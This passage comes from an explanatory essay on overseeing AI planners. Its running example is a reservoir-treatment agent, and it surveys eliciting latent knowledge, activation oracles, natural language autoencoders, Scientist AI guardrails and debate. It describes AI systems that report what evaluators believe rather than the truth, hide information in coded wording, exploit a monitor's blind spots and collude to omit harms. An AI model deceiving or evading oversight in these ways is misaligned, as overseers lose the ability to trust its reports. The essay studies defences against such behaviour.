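where the probabilities come from the agent's own model. A football referee who trusts linesmen who are right 99% of the time, and repeats one of their rare mistakes, is honest but not truthful. So is a referee who wrongly believes that his linesmen took bribes and overrules a correct call. Friedl and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, honest and truthful answers coincide once the agent has enough information to determine the answer and a good enough model to use it.

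This definition of honesty is rather weak for an external utility function. Suppose the reservoir agent thinks there is a 45% chance that the copper will kill the fish. Under this definition, its honest answer is that the fish will live, so the judge gives copper a 9. But with the values used earlier, the plan is worth 9 − 14 × 0.45 = 2.7, less than aeration's 6. The judge would need the agent's probabilities as well as its best guess.

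Friedl and colleagues then add an evaluator, who rewards the agent when its answer matches the evaluator's own best guess. They call an agent robustly capable if it finds the policy with the highest expected reward in every situation under consideration. They prove in Theorem 5.1 that if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes in training, every robustly capable agent is dishonest and gives the answers the evaluator believes. When the evaluator is a person, such an agent is a human simulator.

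A mistake is learnable if the agent can predict it, meaning that the verdict it expects differs from what it thinks is true. Suppose inspectors judge whether a river's fish are alive by how clear the water is. For one river, the agent is 95% sure that the fish are dead but 80% sure that the inspector will record them as alive, so answering "alive" has an 80% chance of earning the reward, compared with 20% for "dead". Random mistakes don't have this effect. If the inspectors recognized dead fish 90% of the time and the agent couldn't predict when they would slip, "dead" would still be the better answer. The theorem is therefore more specific than the warning that any human mistake favours the simulator.

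Theorem 5.2 concerns an evaluator who makes no mistakes in training but would make one in some other situation. The proof compares two goals, giving the most probable answer and giving the answer the evaluator believes:

1. Since the evaluator is always right in training, both goals lead to the same answers there.
2. An agent with either goal therefore gets the highest possible reward.
3. If the training method is indifferent between robustly capable agents, it may produce either one.
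4. In the situation where the evaluator is wrong, the agent that gives the evaluator's answer is dishonest.

So perfect feedback doesn't guarantee honesty. The theorem doesn't give the probability of getting a dishonest agent, which could be 90% or one in a million. The result also relies heavily on the assumption that the training method is indifferent between agents, which the paper defines as meaning that, for all the developers know, it might produce either one. The theorem wouldn't apply to a method with a known tendency to produce direct translators, and the penalties in the ELK contest were attempts to find such a method.

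The paper also assumes that the agent isn't mistaken about what it observes and that it uses the same variables as the developers, which sets aside ontology mismatch. Theorem 5.1 also requires that the agent's answer affect nothing that matters for its reward except the reward itself. This condition suits a reporter that answers questions about recorded episodes, but it fits less well when the answers decide which plan goes ahead.

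The theorem also doesn't cover methods that look inside the agent. An honest agent and an evaluation simulator can give identical answers throughout training, but they arrive at those answers differently. If engineers could detect that difference, they could use it to choose between the agents, and the training method would no longer treat them the same. Friedl and colleagues suggest using such tools to provide feedback, but don't offer a solution themselves.

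There is some reason to think that a capable agent has the knowledge we would want to read. Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved in 2024 that, for almost all environments of a certain kind, an agent that adapts well enough to every change must have learned an accurate causal model of its environment. Friedl and colleagues rely on this result and cite *General agents contain world models* (Richens and others, 2025) to support the broader view that capable agents represent the world internally. However, the 2024 proof treats the agent's goal as known. An honest agent and a simulator could have the same accurate model of the river and the inspector but use it for different purposes, so good performance is evidence that an agent has knowledge, but not that it reports what it knows.

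### Reading a network's activations

Language models process text as long lists of numbers called activations. Early work read these with probes, usually simple classifiers that take activations as input. In 2022, Collin Burns and others found directions in a model's activations that tracked whether statements were true, without using any labels. Later researchers built "quirky" models that sometimes gave wrong answers on purpose, and *Split Personality Training* notes that probes could recover the right answers even then. Others released benchmarks in 2023 for detecting measurement tampering, the problem the SmartVault illustrates.

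A probe trained on human labels can fail in the same way as a reporter. If the activations contain both what is true and what people would believe, and the two match in every labelled example, the probe may learn either one. Access to the activations makes it possible to read what is true, but doesn't ensure that the probe does so.

Newer methods produce text instead of a single yes or no. An activation oracle is a language model that takes another model's activations as input and answers questions about them. Its training follows LatentQA, a method described in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026). Engineers give the target model a prompt that creates a known property, such as a persona, and record the activations. They then train the oracle to answer questions about that property from the recording.

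*Activation Oracles* (2025) tested this with models fine-tuned on facts about a set of personas. The models answered open-ended questions about these facts with more than 80% accuracy, but only about 55% on yes-or-no questions about the same facts, where guessing would get 50%. In the Llama and Qwen families, the oracles did better on the yes-or-no questions than the models themselves. The oracles may have found information that the models had trouble using in that format. Or the activations may have held the facts only weakly, in which case it isn't clear how much the models "knew".

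The oracle's success also depends on which layer it reads. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) tested every layer of four models trained to keep a word secret, to see where the word was readable. Each model had a range of neighbouring layers that worked, but the range differed between models. It ran from about 24% to 50% of the way through the network in Gemma-2-9B, and from about layer 37 to layer 58 in Qwen3.6-27B. An engineer who didn't know the secret would have a harder time finding the right layers.

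### Describing activations well enough to rebuild them

A natural language autoencoder works without questions and answers. One model, the verbalizer, describes an activation in words. Another, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Engineers train the pair to make the rebuilt activation close to the original. The verbalizer's reward therefore depends on how much of the activation its description conveys, regardless of whether a judge likes it.

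*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested verbalizers on twelve models trained to conceal the word "moon", "ship" or "snow". Although the verbalizers had been trained only on the original models, their descriptions still named the hidden word at 14% to 27% of the positions in the text. They named a word hidden by one of the other models at most 2.8% of the time.

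That comparison helps answer a common objection, that a verbalizer might work out what text the model is reading and then write something plausible about it. Models built on the same base received identical instructions and user messages whichever word they were hiding, so that text couldn't reveal the right one. Many other tests lack this safeguard. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites evidence that a reader given only the conversation can solve existing benchmarks, and that verbalizers often report their own knowledge instead of the target model's.

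*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) includes some tests of whether a verbalizer can reveal facts that a model might infer from a text without stating them, such as a blogger's age group or an essay writer's native language (out of nine). The researchers also ask the target model for each fact directly, in 32 phrasings, to check whether the knowledge is latent. This prevents a verbalizer from scoring points for revealing something the model would have said anyway.

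Descriptions also lose information. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) compared how accurately a verbalizer and a probe identified words in the text given to a small model, Pythia-160M. When both found the same share of the words in the text, about 80% of the words the probe identified were correct, compared with 44% to 63% of the verbalizer's. The model's activations therefore held information that the verbalizer omitted or got wrong. A judge could use a verbalizer to suggest what to check, then test for it with a probe, although a probe can test only for things that somebody has thought of.

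Some contestants in the ELK contest had already proposed a similar training goal, which rewarded a reporter when another AI could guess the predictor's activations from its answers. The Alignment Research Center replied that the reporter could hide information in its choice of words, like a spy who marks a message by misspelling certain names. The other AI would learn the code and could then guess the activations even if the answers were false. Natural language autoencoders might develop such a code too. In the Pythia experiment, when the verbalizer described an ordinary version of the model, only 6% of the context words it stated were actually in the context. The figure rose to 44% when the researchers trained the target model to make this information easier to read.

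*MechELK* (2026) reports a more impressive number, claiming to identify latent knowledge in 78.3% of cases where the model's answer was wrong or evasive. The method locates the parts of a network that seem to hold an item of knowledge, tests whether they affect the output, and then adjusts the activations to bring the knowledge out. The 78.3% figure alone doesn't show how often the method would report hidden knowledge where there was none, which also matters to a judge deciding whether to reject a plan.

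Most of these tests use familiar concepts such as "moon" and facts that the researchers planted or could look up. The dead fish would be harder because the judge would need to learn a consequence of a plan that nobody has carried out, possibly from a predictor that has never processed English. A verbalizer that names a secret word at a quarter of positions is useful to an auditor, who can read many positions and see which word recurs, but less useful to a judge who doesn't know which of thousands of predicted changes are harmful.

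### When the search works against the reader

Once a method for reading the agent affects a plan's score, the search selects for the method's errors, just as it does for the judge's. If 1,000 plans lead to perfect footage but only ten of them protect the diamond, a method that catches 99% of the bad plans still passes about ten of them, as many as there are good ones.

The reader may also consistently miss some kinds of tampering. If it detects a photograph placed over the lens but not corrupted memory, a search that keeps refining its best plans will move towards plans that corrupt memory.

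As long as the predictor stays fixed, the search can exploit only the reader's existing blind spots. Training the predictor on the reader's verdicts could create new ones. Whenever the reader detected tampering, training would adjust the predictor, which might then store the same information in a form the reader can't recognize. The improvement on Pythia shows that training can make a network much easier to read, so the wrong incentive could plausibly make one harder to read.

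Retraining the reader to keep up also has risks. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) finds that an activation oracle trained on activations from specialized models can develop blind spots for particular concepts instead of getting better at reading those models. None of these experiments had a planner search for plans that the reader would miss, so they don't show how quickly a reader would fail under that pressure.

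A true direct translator wouldn't have this weakness, because it would report what the predictor's model implies for every plan, leaving no misreadings for the search to find. Christiano and colleagues want one because the agent could then search as widely as before without an incentive to fool the cameras. But an engineer who had built one would struggle to confirm it, since a human simulator gives the same answers in every case that people can check.

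In the reservoir example, a direct translator would expose the copper plan but not the untested enzyme. The enzyme would still score 8 because the agent sincerely expects it to work.

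## Giving the judge its own predictor or a rival describer

Most of the repairs so far leave the judge dependent on the agent. The agent's describer writes the messages, and even a perfect reader of the agent's internal state can find only what the agent's world model contains. The judge could instead consult a second system that makes its own forecast of each plan's outcome, or one that is rewarded for finding faults in the agent's message.

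### A separate model, specification and verifier

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe a family of designs that attach a numerical safety guarantee to an AI system or its outputs. The guarantee comes from three components:

- A world model predicts what would happen if the AI's output took effect.
- A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, in terms the world model uses.
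- A verifier proves that the plan meets the specification according to the world model, or calculates an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

In the reservoir example, engineers would build their own model of the reservoir and the river. They might specify that the chance of copper below the dam reaching the dose that kills fish must be less than 1%. The agent submits its copper plan as a list of actions, with the amount, the date and the position of the dam gates. The model calculates the copper level downstream, the verifier finds that the plan breaks the limit, and the company rejects it. The check doesn't use the describer's message, so the plan is rejected even if the message leaves out the fish.

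A specification of this kind doesn't rank the plans that pass it, so the company would still need a judge to choose among them. Dalrymple and colleagues require that a system be able to satisfy the specification completely, leaving nothing to optimize. The specification also covers only the harms that somebody thought of, as does a judge's test for refusing vague descriptions.

They rank ways of building each component by how much safety each would provide. For specifications, a pool of human judges who rely on their intuitions is at level 1, and a complete encoding of everything people want is at level 7. An external utility function with a human judge is therefore near the bottom of this scale. Verifiers run from level 0 to level 10, and strong guarantees need at least level 8, where the verifier can report how much it has left unchecked.

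Any guarantee depends on the accuracy of the world model. If the model's probability of being wrong at each step is at most ε, a plan that the verifier has proved safe over n steps will actually be safe with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If each step is a week and ε is 1%, a proof that covers a year guarantees only a 59% chance that the plan is safe. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that even a perfect model of physics wouldn't show whether a molecule is poisonous to people, because that also depends on facts about human cells. Likewise, the engineers would need data on algal toxins for their model to catch the enzyme.

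### Scientist AI

For a river, engineers may be able to write much of the world model by hand. For most plans they would have to train one. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and others, proposes a "Scientist AI", a predictor with no goals of its own that answers questions with probabilities. It considers many theories of how the world works and gives more weight to those that are simple and fit the data. It can then act as a guardrail for another AI:

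1. It works out the plausible interpretations of a safety rule. "Do not harm the river" might refer only to drinking water, or also to wildlife.
2. It estimates the probability that the proposed action violates at least one of them.
3. If the probability is above a threshold, the guardrail blocks the action.

Copper might have a 2% chance of breaking the rule if the rule is about drinking water and a 95% chance if it is about wildlife. The guardrail would block copper even if the agent had sincerely read the rule as being about drinking water.

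Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, give a more formal version. Their guardrail compares the risk of acting with the risk of doing nothing, using log-odds, where the log-odds of a probability p is ln(p / (1 − p)):

excess risk = log-odds of harm if the plan goes ahead − log-odds of harm if it doesn't

Suppose the algae alone have a 20% chance of doing serious harm this summer, and the company sets the threshold at 0.5. The probabilities below are invented.

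| Plan | Predicted chance of harm | Excess risk | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 20% | 0 | |
| Aerate the water | 21% | 0.06 | Allowed |
| Add the enzyme | 25% | 0.29 | Allowed |
| Dose with copper | 95% | 4.33 | Blocked |

Without the comparison, a strict limit on harm would block aeration because of a danger that already exists. A predictor with no information about algal toxins might produce the 25% figure for the enzyme.

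Most of the 2026 paper is about whether the predictor itself could be dangerous. Its training must never reward it for the effects of its answers, so it has no incentive to steer events. Bengio and colleagues then prove, under certain assumptions, that

probability that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

Here R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among untrained ones with a similar error on the training objective, and C is the factor by which training can raise that share. If R were one in a million and C were 100, the probability would be at most one in 10,000. The paper argues that R is tiny because a serious harm would require many coordinated underestimates of risk, and that C is small because nothing in the training favours such a pattern. These arguments are about a design, and the paper sets requirements for its first stage, which turns raw text into suitable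 training data, but doesn't supply an algorithm for it.

*AI Safety* (2026) treats the predictor as one guardrail among several, to be combined with independent verification and operational controls.

### Plans from a stronger planner

Bengio and colleagues' theorem concerns predictors that would cause harm through coordinated errors. It covers neither adversarial queries nor errors caused by too little data or computing power. An agent that searches for high-scoring plans can combine these two problems, because it may keep submitting plans until it finds one that the predictor misjudges for lack of data or computing power.

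A second forecast is most useful when the company requests it only once, for the plan the agent has chosen. If the two systems' errors are independent, the search hasn't selected for the second system's errors, so its forecast isn't inflated by the optimizer's curse. This advantage fades if the agent responds to each rejection with its next-best plan. Suppose the agent's 100 highest-scoring plans are all harmful, and the guardrail wrongly passes 2% of harmful plans. If its mistakes are independent from one plan to the next, there is an 87% chance that at least one of the 100 gets through. The company would do better to stop after a few rejections and find out why the agent keeps proposing harmful plans.

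A planner may also be much better at forecasting than the system that checks it. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that checking a proof is far easier than finding one. The planner, or another capable AI, can prove that a plan is safe, and a simple program can check the proof. This catches errors of reasoning, but if the river model leaves out toxins, the enzyme may be unsafe even though the proof is valid.

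They also argue that if an AI can reliably carry out complicated and dangerous plans, the world must be predictable enough for somebody to model it accurately. But the only accurate model might be the planner's own, which the company was trying not to rely on. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* acknowledges that more research is needed on whether a guardrail would be enough, especially against an agent that hides its goals.

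### Errors that predictors share

Engineers often use redundant parts because two independent failures rarely coincide. As Dalrymple and colleagues explain, if each of two components fails at most once in n cases and their failures are independent, both fail at most once in n² cases. If two predictors each missed 10% of toxic plans, and their misses were independent, only 1% of toxic plans would get past both.

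Now suppose that 8% of toxic plans involve a hazard that appears nowhere in the data that trained both predictors. Both miss all of these, and each misses about another 2% at random. Each predictor still misses 10% overall, but together they miss about 8%. Adding a third predictor trained on the same data would hardly help, because it would miss the same 8%.

Shared errors also make averaging forecasts less effective against the optimizer's curse. Suppose the company scores 1,000 equally good plans using forecasts whose errors are normally distributed with standard deviation 1. With one forecast, the expected error in the top plan's score is 3.2. Averaging two forecasts reduces it to 2.3 if their errors are independent, but only to about 3.1 if their errors have a correlation of 0.8.

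The second predictor therefore needs different evidence, such as toxicology studies instead of the reservoir's operating records. This may be hard to arrange for large AI models because they tend to learn from much of the same text. The evidence that capable models increasingly group things in the same way gave some hope of translating between them, but it is also a reason to suspect they share some mistakes.

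Scientist AI could help with hazards that people have already described. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* suggests giving it all existing scientific theories as hypotheses so that it doesn't overlook any of them. If a published study reports that dying algae release toxins, the predictor should raise its estimate of harm from the enzyme, even though the agent learned only from reservoir records. It could still miss a theory that nobody has thought of.

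### Whether the second predictor reports what it knows

A predictor with no goals could still give the answers people expect instead of its best estimate. Friedl and colleagues say their impossibility results, which concern training on an evaluator's feedback, also apply to non-agentic systems such as Scientist AI.

Bengio and colleagues try to avoid this by changing what the predictor learns from. If an inspector writes that the fish are healthy, the data record only that the inspector wrote it. The predictor has to estimate whether the separate statement "the fish are healthy" is true, and it considers this as one explanation of the report, alongside others such as a careless inspector. The company then asks the predictor whether the fish are healthy rather than what an inspector would write.

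The method could still fail for facts that nobody measures directly. The predictor might learn to treat "the fish are healthy" as meaning "a careful inspector would say that the fish are healthy", which would make it a human simulator again. Bengio and colleagues expect the predictor to learn the literal meaning because one fact about the fish can explain many different reports, but they say this premise needs empirical support. They also accept that their design only partly solves the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, since the predictor could have beliefs that it can't express in words.

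### Debate and the missing passport

A critic doesn't have to produce a complete forecast. It only has to find something wrong with the description that the judge already has. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, propose training two models against each other:

1. Both models receive a question, and each gives an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements.
3. A human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information.
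4. One model's gain is the other's loss.

In their example, someone asks where to go on holiday, and one model says Alaska while the other says Bali. Bali sounds warmer, but the first model objects that the person's passport won't arrive in time. The second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The person might not have thought about passports, which neither model mentioned in its first answer.

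A complete description of the trip to Bali would have to cover everything that might matter, but the critic only has to point out one omission that changes the decision, and the judge only has to check that point. Irving and colleagues therefore want judges to rule against a side if one of its arguments is refuted, even if it also made good ones. Their proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, and they say only experiments can show where this is true.

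The same idea can let a judge check a long calculation. Suppose a model claims to have simulated a river for 365 days, and a critic thinks the result is wrong. The model states the river's condition halfway through, and the critic says which half contains the error. They repeat this with the disputed half, and after nine rounds only one day is left. A judge who can check one day's simulation can then settle the whole dispute. Irving and colleagues note that this works only for deterministic simulations, so it would fail for a river model with random weather.

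"AI safety via debate" reports a test of debate on images of handwritten digits. A classifier that saw six pixels identified 59.4% of the digits correctly. When an honest program and a lying one took turns choosing which pixels to reveal, the classifier chose the honest program's answer for 88.9% of the images. The lying program had to commit to one false answer in advance, and it did much better without this rule.

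Neither program could fake a pixel, and debate depends on evidence that can't be faked. Irving and colleagues say it would be useless to debate the result of a coin flip that nobody ever reveals. Nobody can observe next month's fish during the debate either, so a debate about them has to rely on evidence available now.

### The copper plan with a critic

Suppose one model defends copper and the other defends aeration, and the model whose plan the judge chooses gets the reward. The first says copper will clear the water within a week. The second replies that the planned dose will kill the fish below the dam, and cites a tank test in which a lower dose killed the same species. The first might answer that the dam gates will be closed, but the second can show that the plan leaves them open. The judge now gives copper −5 instead of 9, and aeration wins with 6.

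The critic can describe the fish to the judge only if it has information about them. A copy of the agent with access to the agent's forecast would have that information, but a separate model given only the message might not. Even a copy of the agent wouldn't help with the enzyme, because the agent doesn't predict any toxins.

A critic might also know about the fish but have no tank test or other evidence. It could still say that they will die, which might be enough, since the judge prefers aeration once the risk to the fish seems greater than about 21%. But a critic that wants to win would make the same claim about the harmless clay, so the judge learns little from its warning. If judges penalize claims without evidence, the critic may not mention the fish at all.

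Sometimes the critic can prove that a plan would do harm but gains nothing by reporting it. If both models propose copper and disagree only about the dose, dead fish count against both of them. Since one model's gain is the other's loss, neither gains much by mentioning the fish unless its own dose would kill fewer. The company could avoid this by always having one model argue for doing nothing, much as the Scientist AI guardrail compares every plan with abstaining.

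The critic may also have an easier way to win. If it can show that copper costs twice as much as the message claims, the judge may choose aeration without hearing about the river. This does no harm that time, but if the describer then corrects the price and cuts the plan's cost elsewhere, the revised plan may win a later review unless the critic mentions the fish.

### Arguments too tangled to refute

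A critic can also detect that a claim is false without being able to show why. Suppose the description includes the false claim that the fish will survive, supported by 200 technical claims about currents, sediment and water chemistry. One of the 200 is wrong, but neither model can identify which. If the critic has to name the error, its chance of guessing correctly is one in 200.

Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, note that it arose naturally in earlier experiments with debate. Their solution changes the critic's task:

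1. A "prover" breaks its main claim into smaller ones.
2. An "estimator" gives each smaller claim a probability of being true.
3. The prover picks a probability that it thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low.
4. They debate that claim in the same way, until they reach one that a person can judge.

The burden of finding a specific error has moved to the prover. If neither model can find one, the estimator wins.

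Suppose the describer's argument works only if 200 independent claims are all true. If each claim has a 99.9% chance of being true, the fish have at least an 82% chance of surviving. If each has a 99% chance, the argument shows only that their chance is at least 13%. The describer can't win with this argument, because the estimator can assign 99% to every claim and the describer would struggle to show that any one of those figures is too low.

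The same method would reject a true conclusion that depended on 200 uncertain claims. To win, an honest prover needs a "stable" argument, which still works if the probabilities change slightly. For example, it could run five independent tank tests and rely on at least three of them being sound. The argument then holds with 99% probability if each test has a 90% chance of being sound, and with 97% probability if each has an 85% chance.

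Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover with a stable argument can win. They also prove that, even if the argument is unstable, an honest estimator can beat a dishonest prover on average while using about as much computation. The method therefore tends to err by rejecting plans. Clay might lose because the argument for its safety is unstable, but an unstable argument wouldn't let copper win. A July 2026 version corrects the main theorem of an earlier preprint, which defined stability incorrectly. The results are mathematical and assume that people can reliably judge the simplest claims.

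### Experiments with weaker judges

In early experiments, debate helped most when the debaters had read a passage that was hidden from the judge, and their arguments brought out the relevant parts. It helped less when the judge could read the passage too. This is fairly encouraging for an external utility function, whose judge can't see the agent's forecast. However, the forecast may be in a form that nobody can read, so nobody could check quotations from it the way an experimenter can check quotations from a passage.

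Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested the harder case, in which the judge sees the whole problem and the proposed answer. A stronger model solved programming problems or visual logic puzzles and argued for its solution. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct, with or without hearing from a critic. The critic could agree or disagree, so it wasn't forced to attack good answers. The table shows how many points the critic added to the judge's macro-F1, which averages F1 over correct and incorrect solutions:

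| Task | Stronger model | Judge | Change with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | +15.7 |

The two small changes could easily be due to chance. The first gain fell to 7.3 points with simpler instructions but was still statistically significant. In the three pairings where the critic helped, it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked its claims. In the other two, the critic was about as good as the judge, and the judge checked much less once the critic had given its opinion, which the judge treated as testimony. Elasky and colleagues caution that five pairings aren't enough to establish a rule.

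Where the critic helped, judges approved wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected right answers about as often as before. Reducing wrong approvals is more useful for a planner, because search selects for plans that the judge overrates. Letting the two sides reply to each other made no measurable difference, so a single critique may be enough, which would take much less computation.

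Other results depend on the judge. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) found that debate made people more accurate, while hearing a single expert argue for one answer did not. In one setting with AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.85% to 90.40% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.26% to 78.95%. The gain was barely statistically significant, and the loss was not significant.

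Two experts could also try to resolve their disagreement together before the judge decides. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compared this with debate, using GPT-4o and Sonnet 4 as the experts. Cooperation helped the weakest judges by 6.3% on average, but two stronger groups of judges did 3.7% and 2.8% worse with it than with debate. A weak judge may find an agreed explanation easier to follow than a debate. With an external utility function, though, cooperation removes the critic's incentive to expose the describer, and two models that both benefit from a high score could agree not to mention the fish.

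Critics may also become less effective as the agent improves. Elasky and colleagues cite a 2025 study that compared four kinds of oversight game. Debate did best for a given gap in ability, but every method succeeded less often as the system under oversight grew stronger. Elasky and colleagues' own experiment used programs and puzzles whose answers a computer could check, and they leave open whether the results extend to vaguer questions. The models in it also did not search thousands of possible solutions for one that would survive the critic before proposing it.

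The company has to decide what information its critic should have. A copy of the agent is well placed to expose an omission, because it predicts the same fish deaths, but it also wrongly predicts that the enzyme is safe. A critic trained on toxicology studies might detect the enzyme's danger but still lack the agent's prediction of what copper would do to this particular river. Covering both plans would take two critics and a judge who checks both critics' claims.
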